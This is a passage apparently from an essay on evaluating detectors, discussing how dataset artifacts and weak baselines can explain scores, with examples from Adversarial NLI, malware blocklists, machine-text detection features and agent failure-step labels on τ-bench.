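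Beating a baseline has the same limitation. In the worked example, the detector's 110 extra correct answers could come from recognising attacks or from a second artifact that nobody listed. DriftNet beat AgentDrift's baseline of six surface features by a wide margin, but user names and the generator's wording remained possible explanations. If masking another artifact doesn't lower the score, it becomes more likely that the detector is recognising attacks, but no finite list of checks can prove that it is.

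A detector that only matches a weak baseline may have learned little from the input withheld from the baseline. In two of the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset designed to be difficult, a model given both premise and hypothesis scored about 43%, and one given only the hypothesis scored about 42%. The paper attributes the near tie to the difficulty of the test. The first model learned little from the premise, but artifacts didn't give it a high score either.

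### When a proxy is legitimate evidence

A baseline built from supposedly irrelevant features can succeed because one of them is relevant. Poliak and colleagues make this point about language inference. A hypothesis-only model may use world knowledge to judge a hypothesis unlikely, which is arguably part of understanding language, unlike relying on crowd workers' habit of writing "nobody" in contradictions.

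Arp and colleagues' advice to define the detector's objective beforehand helps most with features like server addresses. Blocking servers already known to spread malware is an ordinary security measure, and a classifier that memorises their addresses may do it well. However, its results would not support a claim about detecting malware on new servers. Its developer could report the address-only baseline as the score of a simple blocklist and check how much the full classifier improves on it.

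For other features, a developer can compare the dataset with examples from actual use. If line breaks are equally common in human-written and machine-written submissions to a journal, they are useless for telling the two apart there, whatever their AUC on the benchmark. A feature is also less useful if an attacker can easily change it. Anyone can re-wrap a text without changing its meaning, so a detector that relied on line breaks would be easy to evade even if the correlation were real.

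Word length is a harder case. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that human-written and machine-written abstracts in some collections differ in average word length. They regard this as a real difference in style, but note that such differences can reverse in other settings. A detector could reasonably use word length for the models and kinds of text on which it has been checked, but not for every future model.

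Sometimes a baseline succeeds because the labels follow a convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks that label the step at which an agent's run went wrong. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, replaying the runs could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. For most of the others, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step is nearly always right. On only the failures with a verified step, position-based rules performed close to random. Fixing the labels comes first in such a case, because even a detector that ignored position would still be learning where agents give up.
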